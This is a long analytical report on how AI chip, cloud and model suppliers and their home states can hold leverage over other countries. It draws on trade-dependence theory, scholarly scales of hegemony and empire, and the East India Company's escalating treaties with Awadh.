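# Tiers of control: how AI suppliers and the states behind them can hold leverage over other jurisdictions

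## What leverage means and which parts of AI can be withheld

Most countries that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) buy some essential part of it abroad. A handful of companies make the specialised chips, a small group of very large cloud companies rents out data centres full of them, and developers in the United States and China build the most capable models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. If a government's hospitals or tax office run on these supplies, a foreign company, or the state whose laws bind that company, could attach conditions to them or take them away. It is unclear how much control this gives the suppliers over other jurisdictions (states, or bodies such as the European Union, that make and enforce law), and whether that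 control comes in steps, like those historians find between a sphere of influence and a colony.

### Influence, leverage and control

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by offering, conditioning or withdrawing something it needs. It is narrower than influence, which covers every way of changing what others do, including persuasion and example. It also differs from control, because the other party can still refuse and take the loss. A government controls the firms on its own soil because it can tax and regulate them. It lacks that control over foreign firms and ministries, and *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) explains that it therefore has to change their incentives. The paper also recalls an older distinction between power over a particular actor and power over the rules that everyone works under. A supplier that has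 written the rules may rarely need to threaten anyone.

A company's leverage and its home state's leverage are easy to confuse because both often depend on control of the same product or service. Governments can restrict exports of processors, chip-making equipment, design tools or cloud services. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that firms can ration scarce capacity, change licence terms and interfaces, or decline to serve a whole jurisdiction. As Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without needing an order from Washington, because the company ran the service and set the terms. Segal thinks AI companies could do something similar to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

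When the home government does give an order, the law overrides the company's contracts and goodwill, so a company can promise continued supply only where the decision is its own. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls it all too foreseeable that governments will press AI companies to act as tools of foreign policy. The companies do not always go along. The Pentagon designated the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

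### Trade dependence as power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade becomes a source of power. Hirschman, an economist who had escaped Nazi-occupied Europe, wanted to explain the economic pressure that Germany had put on its neighbours before the war. He reasoned that a country which gains from trade has something to lose if its partner stops trading. How much it would lose depends on how easily it could find other suppliers and buyers. A large economy can usually replace a small partner more easily than the small partner can replace it, so the large economy's threat to stop trading is stronger. This imbalance can arise without anyone planning it. Hirschman observed that even before Hitler took power, Germany had turned towards south-eastern Europe because Germany and the countries there were all short of sound currency.

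Hirschman's argument is about what would happen after a break in trade, but he and most of his successors measured only existing trade flows. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries among eighty economies and compares the two sides' losses. In the model, buyers who lose a supplier turn to their remaining suppliers of the same input, part of the lost trade never recovers, and prices stay fixed. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one per cent or less. The size of the two economies accounts for most of the imbalance in losses, and the trade balance accounts for almost none of it.

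By this measure, the United States has more leverage over each of its 79 partners than they have over it. In an earlier model by Ernest Liu and David Yang, described in Harvard Gazette's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025), China has outsized influence and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Both results can be right, because the first compares the United States with each partner and the second compares its influence with the size of its economy. But neither isolates AI, because a model with fifty industries averages irreplaceable chips with many replaceable goods.

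How long a loss lasts matters as well as its size. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called the immediate loss from a disruption *sensitivity*, and the loss that remains after a country has adjusted *vulnerability*. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo. If one can open its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no oil in the ground, the country without oil is far more vulnerable. A supplier's lasting leverage depends on its customers' vulnerability. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's figures are closer to measuring sensitivity, because they record what a country would lose if the relationship ended today.

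### When a threat works

A threat to withhold something works only if the target would lose more from the withholding than from complying, even after turning to its outside option (the best substitute it could find, counting the time and money needed to get it). The threatener must also be able to bear its own losses from carrying out the threat.

Clayton and colleagues put the target's side into a formula. If a supplier cuts off goods that make up a share Ω of a country's spending, the country's loss of welfare is

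β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

where σ measures how easily the country can substitute other goods for the missing ones, and β, a number between zero and one, measures how output responds when all inputs grow together. The formula holds for σ above one; at one or below, the loss of any single input stops production altogether. Suppose the goods at risk are a tenth of spending. Lowering σ from 5 to 1.5 multiplies the loss by eight, although the trade figures have not moved.

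The formula does not account for time, so the following example, with invented numbers, includes it. A country runs its public services on a foreign AI system. A cut-off would cost the country $100 million a month until a substitute is working, plus $50 million for the switch. The supplier's government demands that the country drop a tax on foreign technology companies, which would cost it $1 billion.

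| | Substitute ready in three months | Substitute ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | 3 × $100m + $50m = $350m | 36 × $100m + $50m = $3,650m |
| Cost of complying | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Cheaper course | Refuse | Comply |

The first month of a cut-off costs the country the same in both columns, so its sensitivity is the same, but the total loss depends on how long it must wait for a substitute. If the wait is three years, the country does better to comply, even if it suspects a bluff, as long as it puts the chance of a real cut-off above roughly 27 per cent (the $1,000 million cost of complying divided by the $3,650 million loss from a cut-off). Preparations that shortened the wait to nine months, rather than three, would be enough to let it hold out, because the loss would fall to $950 million, just under the cost of complying.

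Now suppose that the supplier would lose $10 million of profit a month for the five years left on the contract, because a customer it has cut off will not come back. That is $600 million. If the government could not withstand its own company's objections to losing that much, its threat would be a bluff. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, argues more generally that a target believes a threat only if the sending government can withstand pressure from those at home who would bear the losses. He adds that the good a target needs most may also be the one that earns the sender's exporters the most. However, a government that deals with many countries may accept a loss in one quarrel so that others take its next threat seriously. It can also combine threats, such as a warning about chips with one about tariffs or bank payments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger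 (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, argue that a dominant country's power comes from this ability to coordinate threats across unrelated dealings.

Lopsided dependence does not guarantee political influence. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to explain why. Trading partners already bargain over price, and the stronger one can take its advantage in money. It will ask for a political concession instead only if the concession is worth more to it than the money, and the other side will agree only if it would rather concede than pay. Whether both conditions hold does not depend on how lopsided the trade is. A state that had already got the best possible terms from its trade would have nothing left to exchange for political favours. Ten years earlier, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman had come to doubt, on other grounds, that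 trade gives as much influence as his book had implied. The bargaining objection probably has less force in AI than in trade that a state runs for itself, because companies set the prices while governments make the threats, so a government can threaten whatever gain the company's price leaves to the buyer.

Clayton and colleagues show that a country which expects to be threatened moves production home in advance, which weakens the threat. This takes a long time in AI hardware because new suppliers and manufacturing routes are slow to test and approve. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also warns that a country has to check its alternatives at each stage of the supply chain, because a second chip designer adds little safety if both designers depend on the same factory, memory supplier or cloud platform.

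### What a supplier can withhold

| What the supplier withholds | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | Whether it reaches what is already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The exporting state, through licences; the manufacturer, through allocation | Shipments stop at once, but the shortage builds over months and years | No: installed chips go on working |
| Data-centre operation | The operator, and the state whose law binds it | As fast as the operator can close an account | Yes: it stops whatever runs there |
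| Model access | The developer or the cloud company that hosts the model, and their home states | Days or less | Yes for a hosted model; no for a downloaded one |
| Updates | Whoever maintains the software | Slowly, as flaws go unrepaired | In part: the old version runs but ages |
| Deployment terms | The supplier, or a state that writes terms into a licence | At once on a hosted service | Only where the supplier can observe or block use |

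Chips are the part of the AI supply with the most bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC is central to manufacturing the most advanced processors, a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory, and the American company Nvidia combines the leading AI processors with the software that most developers use to program them. A state with authority over one of these bottlenecks can stop new deliveries but cannot take back chips already delivered, though it might one day be able to disable them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, so buyers would still depend on the licence after the sale. The think tank said that existing versions of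 the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all of them. The Chip Security Act, which was before the US Congress in April 2026, has the more modest aim of keeping exported chips from ending up with adversaries, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

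Who runs a data centre day to day matters more than who owns the land. American cloud providers control the accounts, updates, encryption and machines, which make up most of what worries foreign governments. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies run key facilities there and remain subject to American law. Chavez judges that contracts and technical safeguards can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one.

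Access to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, can be cut off faster than any other part of AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and without regard to alliances. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. Users of an open-weight model, however, can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines, so the developer cannot take back the version they have, though it can refuse them the next one.

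How useful such a model is as an outside option depends on the job. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards off. A ministry that wants letters translated may never notice that gap, but its cyber-defence agency would.

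Updates and deployment terms draw less attention than cut-offs, but they give a supplier leverage over a customer who stays connected. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how a supplier can build refusals and usage limits into the model, or change the model or its safety filters so that it handles the same request differently from one month to the next. A customer can guard against this by securing the right to stay on a fixed version or return to an earlier one. Without that right, even a well-meant improvement deepens its dependence. States can also set terms through export licences. American licences, Chavez notes, are revocable "in whole or in part, without notice", so an unfinished delivery remains subject to the licence's conditions.

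The AI economy depends on more than these five supplies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls a map of chips, cloud and models too narrow, because the AI build-out also needs energy and raw materials. AI suppliers depend on other countries for some of these. China, for example, refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which chips and data centres need. Countries with little or no AI industry may still have cheap electricity, critical minerals, valuable data or a market too large for AI companies to give up. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, expects them to use such assets to deter a cut-off. It also suggests that each country may be able to do this only once, before the AI companies find another source.

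## How historians and political scientists have graded domination

Leverage leaves the weaker party free to refuse. Historians and political scientists who grade domination usually start with stronger forms of control, in which the weaker party no longer makes certain decisions itself or accepts the stronger party's commands as legitimate. They use the same terms (hegemony, empire, protectorate) in different senses because they rank relationships by different variables.

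### Which decisions the weaker side keeps

In *The Evolution of International Society*, Watson (1992), a former British diplomat, ranks relationships by how much control an outside power has over a community's decisions. His spectrum runs from absolute independence to absolute empire, neither of which occurs in practice, and is divided into four bands. An independent state has the final say over its external and domestic affairs, though alliances and economic pressure narrow its choices. Under hegemony, some power can "lay down the law" about how the system works, shaping the members' dealings with one another but leaving them to govern themselves at home. Under dominion, that power also determines part of their internal government, but they remain separate states. Watson uses "empire" to mean direct administration from the centre.

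A hegemon can be a group of countries. Watson applies the word to the five great powers that managed Europe together after 1815, and argues that the victors at the great peace settlements largely imposed the rules of European international society. He finds that leading powers stay in continual dialogue with the rest rather than ruling by decree, and that both sides weigh what the arrangement is worth to them.

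The four bands are convenient divisions of a continuous spectrum. A relationship can move along the spectrum over time, and one power can have several kinds of relationship at once, with a core that it administers directly and looser layers of dominion and hegemony around it. Watson also compares the spectrum to the arc of a pendulum, with its lowest point somewhere between hegemony and dominion, and asks whether systems tend to return to that point as strong powers extend their control and weaker ones resist.

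The American political scientist Michael Doyle uses a simpler test in *Empires* (1986). He defines empire as a relationship, formal or informal, in which one state controls the effective political sovereignty of another society. A state that controls only another's foreign policy is a hegemon, while one that also controls its domestic policy has an empire. Sparta, his model hegemon, led its allies in war and mostly left their internal affairs alone. Athens, his model empire, collected tribute from its allies, drew important trials into its own courts and interfered in their constitutions.

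The two scales put the Soviet Union's Cold War relations with eastern Europe in different categories. Watson calls them dominion, because Poland and Hungary remained formally independent states. They were an empire by Doyle's test, because Moscow had effective control of domestic as well as foreign policy. Both scales grade only control that a power already exercises. A country that bought all its computing abroad, and had never faced a demand in return, would count as independent on either scale, however much leverage its supplier held.

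### Informal empire

Historians of the British Empire long measured it by its colonies. Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, compared this to judging an iceberg by the part above the water. By 1880 Britain had about £1.2 billion of credit abroad, at most a sixth of it in the formal empire. Much of Britain's expansion took place in countries it did not govern, and in some of them it used political power to make conditions safe for trade. The result was informal empire, the effective control of a legally independent polity.

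Brazil was an early case. The British navy carried the Portuguese royal family there after its breach with Napoleon. In 1810 Britain's representative extracted a trade treaty with no end date that set lower duties on British imports than on Portugal's own goods. Later in the century Britain seldom had to intervene in Argentina or Brazil, because the classes that lived off foreign trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions that trade needed.

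In southern Africa, Britain's leverage was geographical. Between 1852 and 1877 it did not formally control the inland Boer republics, but they depended on British ports. These ports were a chokepoint, a point that others must pass through and from which its holder can exclude them. Britain annexed Natal and kept the Boers away from other harbours on the Indian Ocean so that the republics would not acquire an outside option.

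Gallagher and Robinson describe a range of political ties, from a vague paramountcy to outright possession. How tight the tie became depended on the territory's economic value, the strength of its institutions, its rulers' willingness to collaborate and its society's ability to absorb economic change without outside control. It also depended on whether politics at home and abroad allowed Britain to intervene, and on how far rival European powers left it free to act. Formal and informal empire therefore differ in degree, and a region could pass from one to the other, as India did when it moved from informal to formal association with Britain and, after independence, back to informal association.

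In this account, a move up any ladder of control can mean that a power's influence over the local government has failed. British governments preferred informal methods because they were cheaper, and turned to annexation when those methods stopped working. In Egypt, foreign loans had wrecked the state's finances by the 1870s, and the joint British and French financial control that followed provoked a revolt. Britain sent an expedition in 1882, intending to restore a cooperative government and then leave, but the expedition damaged the existing structure of rule so badly that Britain had to stay.

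Trade did not always bring control, either. British business turned the cotton-growing American South into something like a colonial economy, but the industrial regions of the United States were strong enough to win tariffs against British goods. Russia refused free trade and Britain could not force it to agree, so Britain promoted grain from the Ottoman Empire, where diplomatic pressure worked better. Britain won two wars in China but gained few new customers there.

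Attard, in *Informal Empire*, writes that the term has been contentious since 1953 because historians disagreed about whether to accept a new concept of empire at all. D. C. M. Platt, one of the best-known objectors, argued in 1968 that mid-Victorian governments had asked for equal access to foreign markets and were reluctant to do more for British traders. If he was right, "informal empire" is a political name for ordinary commercial success. Gallagher and Robinson had already partly answered this objection, because they count economic expansion as imperialism only where power is used to adjust a weaker region's political conditions. That test is workable for the 1810 treaty but harder to apply to Argentina later in the century, where local politicians did what British investors wanted without needing instructions.

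### Suzerainty and protectorate in law

Lawyers developed their own terms for these relationships, including suzerainty. In this report, suzerainty means supremacy over another polity's external relations while that polity keeps its internal government, which is roughly what the British claimed over the Indian princes. The word has also been used more loosely, and Watson leaves it out of the four bands as too vague. In international law it usually means that one state exercises political control over another, but in much of history it meant a shadowy overlordship with little practical effect. The Treaty of Berlin, for example, placed Bulgaria under the Ottoman sultan's suzerainty in 1878, yet Bulgaria fought a war with Serbia on its own account in 1885 and sent delegates to the peace conference at The Hague in 1899.

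A protectorate is a polity that gives up an independent foreign policy, usually by treaty, in return for protection. The protector's other powers vary. In 1923, in a dispute over French nationality decrees in Tunisia and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a protector's powers depend on the treaties that created the protectorate and on the terms on which other states recognised it. Gallagher and Robinson note that a protecting power in Africa originally had no duty to pacify or administer the region, but that changes in international law after 1885 imposed one. British ministers had liked protectorates because they were cheap, but after these changes the status became a step towards colonial government.

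Suzerainty is a rank, while a protectorate is an arrangement with written terms. Governments argued over the rank even when the terms mattered more. Britain's 1881 convention with the Transvaal, one of the Boer republics, reserved British suzerainty. A new convention in 1884 left out the word but kept a British veto over most of the republic's treaties, and British ministers later insisted that suzerainty had survived.

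The state with legal authority over a territory was also not always the one that controlled it. After 1882 Britain was directly responsible for Egypt's defence, debts and development, but the Ottoman sultan remained Egypt's suzerain until Britain declared a protectorate in 1914.

### Authority as a bargain

International relations scholars usually call the world anarchic because no government stands above the states. In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) accepts this for the system as a whole but denies that every pair of states within it must be anarchic too. One state can have authority over another, meaning the right to command it, without any law granting that right, as long as both keep up a bargain. The dominant state provides order, including protection from attack and some assurance that others will respect property and keep agreements. The subordinate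 state obeys the commands needed to maintain that order and regards them as legitimate.

Authority in this sense combines a right to command, a duty to obey and a right to punish disobedience. It can be narrow, so a subordinate may accept that it must not ally with the dominant state's rivals but still reject an order to join a war. Lake measures hierarchy by the number of a state's actions that another can legitimately regulate, with separate scales for security and economics. The security scale runs from ordinary diplomacy through spheres of influence to protectorates, and the economic scale runs from market exchange through economic zones to dependency. In an empire, the subordinate takes orders on a broad range of both security and economic matters. G. John Ikenberry, reviewing Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), writes that these relationships vary by how much sovereignty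 the weaker state cedes.

Lake built four indicators to measure American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000:

| Scale | Indicator | How Lake computes it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | American troops | Troops in the country ÷ its population | Panama |
| Security | Lack of independent alliances | 1 ÷ (1 + number of allies that are not also American allies); zero for a country with no American alliance | Nearly all countries in the Americas and Western Europe |
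| Economic | Exchange-rate regime | Four steps: floating; crawling peg to the dollar; fixed to the dollar; currency board or adoption of the dollar | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Economic | Relative trade dependence | Trade with the United States ÷ GDP, minus the same ratios for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below zero | Canada |

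Troops count because they can drag their host into a war or hold it back from one. American forces in South Korea guaranteed that the United States would be drawn into a war if the North attacked, and they restrained the South from provoking one. The alliance indicator resembles the outside option in bargaining. An American ally with no other partners scores 1, while one with three allies of its own scores 0.25 because it can seek help elsewhere. Lake divides each indicator by its highest value in 1995, adds the two in each pair and rescales the sums in the same way. Panama then ranks as the most subordinate country in security, and Canada in economics.

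Economic and security hierarchy can change separately. After the Second World War, the countries of Western Europe tied their currencies to the dollar and hosted large American forces. When the United States abandoned fixed exchange rates in the 1970s, its economic hierarchy over them disappeared, but the troops and the alliance remained.

If subordinates exchange sovereignty for protection, they should need to spend less on their own defence. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that they do spend significantly less relative to GDP. *Rules and Enforcement*, a set of teaching notes, reanalyses Lake's data with a different statistical model that also accounts for wealth, democracy, military capability, other alliances and current disputes. In that model, a country one point higher on the security index spends a share of its GDP on defence that is about 77 per cent smaller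 (a coefficient of −1.46). One point is the difference between no hierarchy and Panama in 1995. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 38 to 91 per cent.

The same notes estimate how often countries start militarised disputes. At the bottom of the security index the predicted chance is as high as 8 per cent a year, and it falls below 1 per cent for countries scoring between 2 and 3. (Scores can exceed 1 because the index takes 1995 as its base, and American hierarchy was stronger in earlier decades.)

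The economic index shows no clear relationship with defence spending or disputes. Lake also found none with defence spending, and suggested either that the index measures economic subordination badly or that economic subordination does not bring American protection. The second explanation matters for AI because depending on American chips does not come with a promise of American defence. A country that depends on them may be giving up freedom of action without getting the protection that Lake's bargain offers in return.

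Lake reports three further effects. Subordinate states are more open to trade, especially with countries under the same dominant state, because they share its rules and can expect it to help settle disputes. Dominant states are more likely to come to a subordinate's aid in a crisis. Subordinates are also more likely to follow the dominant state into war, even when they have no immediate interest in the fight and contribute few or no troops. Nearly all Latin American states did this in the two world wars.

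It is less certain how far hierarchy causes these effects. Lake acknowledges that most of them lose statistical significance once the models include a separate term for each region. A reasonable explanation is that hierarchy itself clusters by region, so the regional terms absorb much of its effect, but this leaves open whether Caribbean countries behave alike because they are under American authority or because they share a region. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky Allen (2015) found that larger American deployments in the NATO region were associated with higher defence spending by the allies. This runs against the simple bargain and suggests that some allies add to American protection instead of relying on it.

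### Separate bargains with each subordinate

In *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, Nexon and Wright (2007) identify an empire by the pattern of its connections. In their ideal type, a core governs each periphery through local intermediaries, such as a client king or a favoured party, and makes a different bargain with each periphery. One may pay tribute and keep its own courts, while another supplies soldiers in return for lower taxes. The peripheries have few ties with each other, so the network looks like a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim.

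The core of an empire with five peripheries needs five relationships to govern them. The peripheries could have ten relationships among themselves, but in a pure case they have none, so a revolt in one does not easily spread to the rest. Unequal bargains also discourage joint revolt, because a periphery with good terms has little reason to risk them for a neighbour with bad ones. Among independent states, the weak may combine against the strong to restore a balance of power. Nexon and Wright argue that divide and rule replaces this balancing in an empire.

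The drawback for the core is that it has to justify its bargains to very different audiences, and a concession that keeps one loyal may look like favouritism to another. Much of the politics also shifts to the peripheries, where intermediaries deal with both the core and their own population.

In Lake's account of the United States, by contrast, the rim of ties among subordinates helped the dominant power enforce its rules. Members of the Organization of American States voted for sanctions on Cuba in 1964, and when American troops intervened in the Dominican Republic the next year, the organization turned the operation into a multilateral force. In Europe the United States combined the two patterns. It joined its allies together in NATO, under a supreme commander who was always an American general, and also negotiated separate agreements with aid recipients for military facilities. A rim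 probably strengthens a leading power whose authority the members accept and weakens one they want to be rid of. The scales therefore have to measure consent to distinguish the two cases.

Some scholars doubt that comparisons with empires are useful. Alexander Motyl, reviewing two books on the subject in *Foreign Affairs*, concluded that the search for lessons from past empires had yielded little. *America and Empire* (2007) replies that American political scientists had mostly neglected the theory of empire, and credits Nexon and Wright with filling the gap. Their theory allows for the possibility that a powerful state is not an empire, and they judge that American power was more imperial during the Cold War than when they wrote.

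### Whether compliance shows consent

Lake's theory depends on subordinates accepting the dominant state's right to command, but its indicators, such as troops and trade flows, can be present without that acceptance. Panama had the highest security score in 1995, six years after the United States used its bases there to overthrow and seize the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega.

Lake argues that legitimate authority includes a right to punish, and that no ruler can sustain coercion without broad agreement among the ruled. In his view, a host that accepts foreign troops and builds them into its defence plans has treated their presence as normal. He reads trade the same way, and infers that a government that goes for decades without diversifying its trading partners has tacitly accepted its main partner's influence. This second inference is weak, because staying is poor evidence of consent when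 a country would lose heavily by leaving. Canada would lose heavily from a break with the United States, and it trades so much with the United States largely because the two countries are neighbours.

Watson makes the more modest claim that any effective hegemony needs at least acquiescence, but that members who merely put up with a superior differ from members who think there ought to be one. The difference is easiest to see when a viable alternative appears. After the dollar system broke up, Western European governments spent years building a currency of their own, but they stayed in NATO. Their acceptance of American leadership seems to have been deeper in security than in money, although the Soviet threat also made leaving NATO more dangerous than leaving the dollar.

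Even real consent may come from only part of a country. Lake's later book *Indirect Rule* describes an allied group inside the client state that adopts the policies the dominant state prefers in exchange for that state's support. The arrangement is more likely when the dominant state has large assets at risk and the costs of governing are low. It also produces anti-Americanism. The group in office has consented, but those who lose by its policies may see only foreign rule, and a single score for the country hides this division.

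### The questions behind the scales

*The Elephant in the Room of International Relations* argues that research on hierarchy, hegemony and international authority has largely developed separately, and proposes "rule" as a concept to connect them. Another way to connect them is to compare the scales on four points: which affairs the stronger side controls, by what means, with what consent, and how hard it would be for the weaker side to leave. The scales cover the first point most fully and the last one least, although leverage depends most on how hard it is to leave. Lake comes closest to measuring this, since each step on the exchange-rate scale is harder to undo than the one before.

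| Scale | Which affairs? | By what means? | With what consent? | At what cost of exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | External relations, then internal government, then all administration | Rules and pressure; more open coercion under dominion; officials under empire | At least acquiescence | Loss of order and security; not measured |
| Doyle | Foreign policy alone, or domestic policy too | Any, formal or informal, that give effective control | Not part of the definition | Not measured |
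| Gallagher and Robinson | Whatever trade and strategy require | Treaties, loans, ports and warships; annexation as a last resort | Collaboration by local rulers or classes | Lost markets and credit, and possibly annexation |
| Legal categories | Foreign relations, plus whatever the treaty adds | Treaty, or a claim of superior rank | Formal agreement, sometimes under pressure | Depends on the treaty and on recognition by other states |
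| Lake | Security and economic policy, scored separately | Protection, bases, alliances, currency and trade | Essential: without it there is no authority | Lost protection, new allies to find, a currency tie to undo |
| Nexon and Wright | Different for each periphery | Local intermediaries and separate bargains | Justified differently to each audience | High for a periphery acting alone |

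## The East India Company and the Indian states

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. By the 1850s it governed most of India. By then it had been through nearly all the relationships that Watson, Doyle and Lake rank, sometimes with a single Indian state. Awadh (Oude or Oudh in British documents), a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain, was its ally for ninety years before the Company annexed it in 1856.

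### From trading rights to taxes

The charter gave the Company a monopoly among English merchants, but it did not bind the Mughal emperor, whose officials decided which foreigners could open a warehouse and what duty they paid. In 1717 the emperor let the Company trade free of customs in Bengal for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees stretched the exemption to cover their private trade, and the dispute over lost revenue helped cause a war with Bengal's governor, the nawab. Company troops defeated him at Plassey in 1757, and the Company installed a successor who owed it his position. In 1764, at Buxar, its troops beat the combined forces of the emperor, a deposed nawab of Bengal and the ruler of Awadh.

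In August 1765 the emperor made the Company his tax collector in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Under this right, the *diwani*, the emperor remained sovereign in law and the nawab kept charge of criminal justice for the time being. The Company could now buy goods and pay soldiers out of Indian taxes, so it needed to ship less silver to India. The cost of the army soon strained even Bengal's revenue, and the Company looked to its allies to share it.

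### The terms of a subsidiary alliance

Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler paid the Company to defend him with its own troops. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, brought Hyderabad into the system in 1798 and the Maratha leader at Poona in 1802. By then the usual terms were:

- The Company stationed a force in the ruler's territory, and he paid for it in cash or land.
- He dealt with other states only with the Company's consent.
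- He dismissed other Europeans from his service and hired no more without permission.
- He received a Resident, a British official who lived at his court and handled relations with the Company.

The ruler kept his throne, his courts, his tax officials and usually some soldiers. But because he could rely on the Company's infantry, he had less reason to maintain a good army, and the ban on outside dealings kept him from looking for a cheaper protector. The infantry could also put down a revolt, so he depended less on his subjects' goodwill.

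Michael Fisher's *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (online 2008) describes how one Resident could control a regional state through "advice" to its prince. Later administrators copied the arrangement elsewhere because it spared them the economic and political burdens of annexation. Fisher's *Indirect rule in India* (1991) treats the residencies' Indian staff as a third group alongside the Residents and the rulers.

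Historians have usually explained Indian rulers' alliances with the Company by its military strength, or by the rulers' failure to see where the alliance would lead. In *Commitment and Conquest*, Oak and Swamy (2009) argue that the Company's strength alone could have driven the Indian states to unite against it. They think the states did not unite because the Company's promises to each of them were more credible than their promises to one another. *Myopia or strategic behavior* (2012), by the same two economists, studies the negotiations before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92, by which time Parliament had passed a law limiting unprovoked attacks by the Company. It finds that the Company's allies were not short-sighted.

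### Parliament takes control of the Company

Despite collecting Bengal's taxes, the Company was close to bankruptcy by 1772 and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 put the civil and military government of Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, and required the directors in London to show ministers their correspondence on Indian government and revenue.

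The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, of ministers and other privy councillors, which could overrule the directors on war, diplomacy and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It forbade the governor-general to start a war without authority from London, unless an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British or a state they had promised to defend. Each new alliance therefore gave him more circumstances in which he could go to war without London's approval.

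London's distance from India also delayed the directors' responses. Wellesley's predecessor, Sir John Shore, reported a new treaty with Awadh on 5 March 1798, and the directors' letter approving it is dated 15 May 1799, more than fourteen months later. By then Wellesley had been in India for a year and was about to send Awadh a Resident who shared his plans for changing the treaty.

### Awadh and the price of protection

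Most of the figures below come from the charge that James Paull, a member of Parliament, brought against Wellesley in 1806. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, prints the charge in full. Paull was arguing against Wellesley, but he quotes the treaties at length.

| Year | What the Company gained | Yearly cost to Awadh (million rupees) | What the ruler kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | A defensive alliance | The expenses of Company troops when they came to his aid | His government and his own foreign policy |
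| 1773 | A fixed price for the use of a brigade | 2.5 | The same, with an agreed limit on his army |
| 1775 | A higher price, and the district of Benares | 3.1 | The same, with less land |
| 1781 | A paid guard for the Resident, and a say in the ruler's spending | 3.4 | His government, subject to financial advice |
| 1787 | One consolidated payment | 5.0 | His government, with a promise of non-interference |
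| 1798 | At least 10,000 troops in Awadh, the fortress of Allahabad and control of foreign relations | 7.6 | "Full authority" over his lands, troops and subjects |
| 1801 | Half the territory and the disbanding of most of his army | No payment, but the lost land had yielded 13.5 | The other half, under British advice |
| 1856 | The rest | None: the Company took all the revenue | A title and a pension of 1.2 million, if he signed |

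In 1773 the Company promised to demand no more from Awadh than the agreed price for its troops. In 1775 it swore to ask nothing new of the next nawab, or ruler, Asaf-ud-Daula, for as long as he lived. The payment nevertheless tripled between 1773 and 1798. The early figures understate the burden, because the Company kept charging for additional temporary units until the nawab declared in 1781 that he could not pay for them.

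The Company first gained a say in Awadh's internal affairs in 1781, through the debt Awadh owed it. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, withdrew the extra troops, and the nawab agreed to take his advice on cutting expenses and allocating revenue. The agreement stated that the Company's only interest in the matter was getting its money back.

Lord Cornwallis loosened the Company's control in 1787. He cancelled some of its old claims, fixed the payment at 5 million rupees and ordered the Resident to avoid "both the reality and appearance" of interference. This settlement lasted ten years, which fits Oak and Swamy's view that allies had reason to trust the Company.

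Asaf-ud-Daula died in 1797. The Company removed his young successor on the ground that he was not really the late nawab's son, and in January 1798 enthroned Asaf-ud-Daula's brother, Saadat Ali. A month later Saadat Ali signed a treaty that raised the yearly payment by more than a third and charged him another 1.2 million rupees for the cost of putting him on the throne. The treaty confirmed his full authority at home but required him, if he fell behind on payments, to give whatever security the Company found satisfactory.

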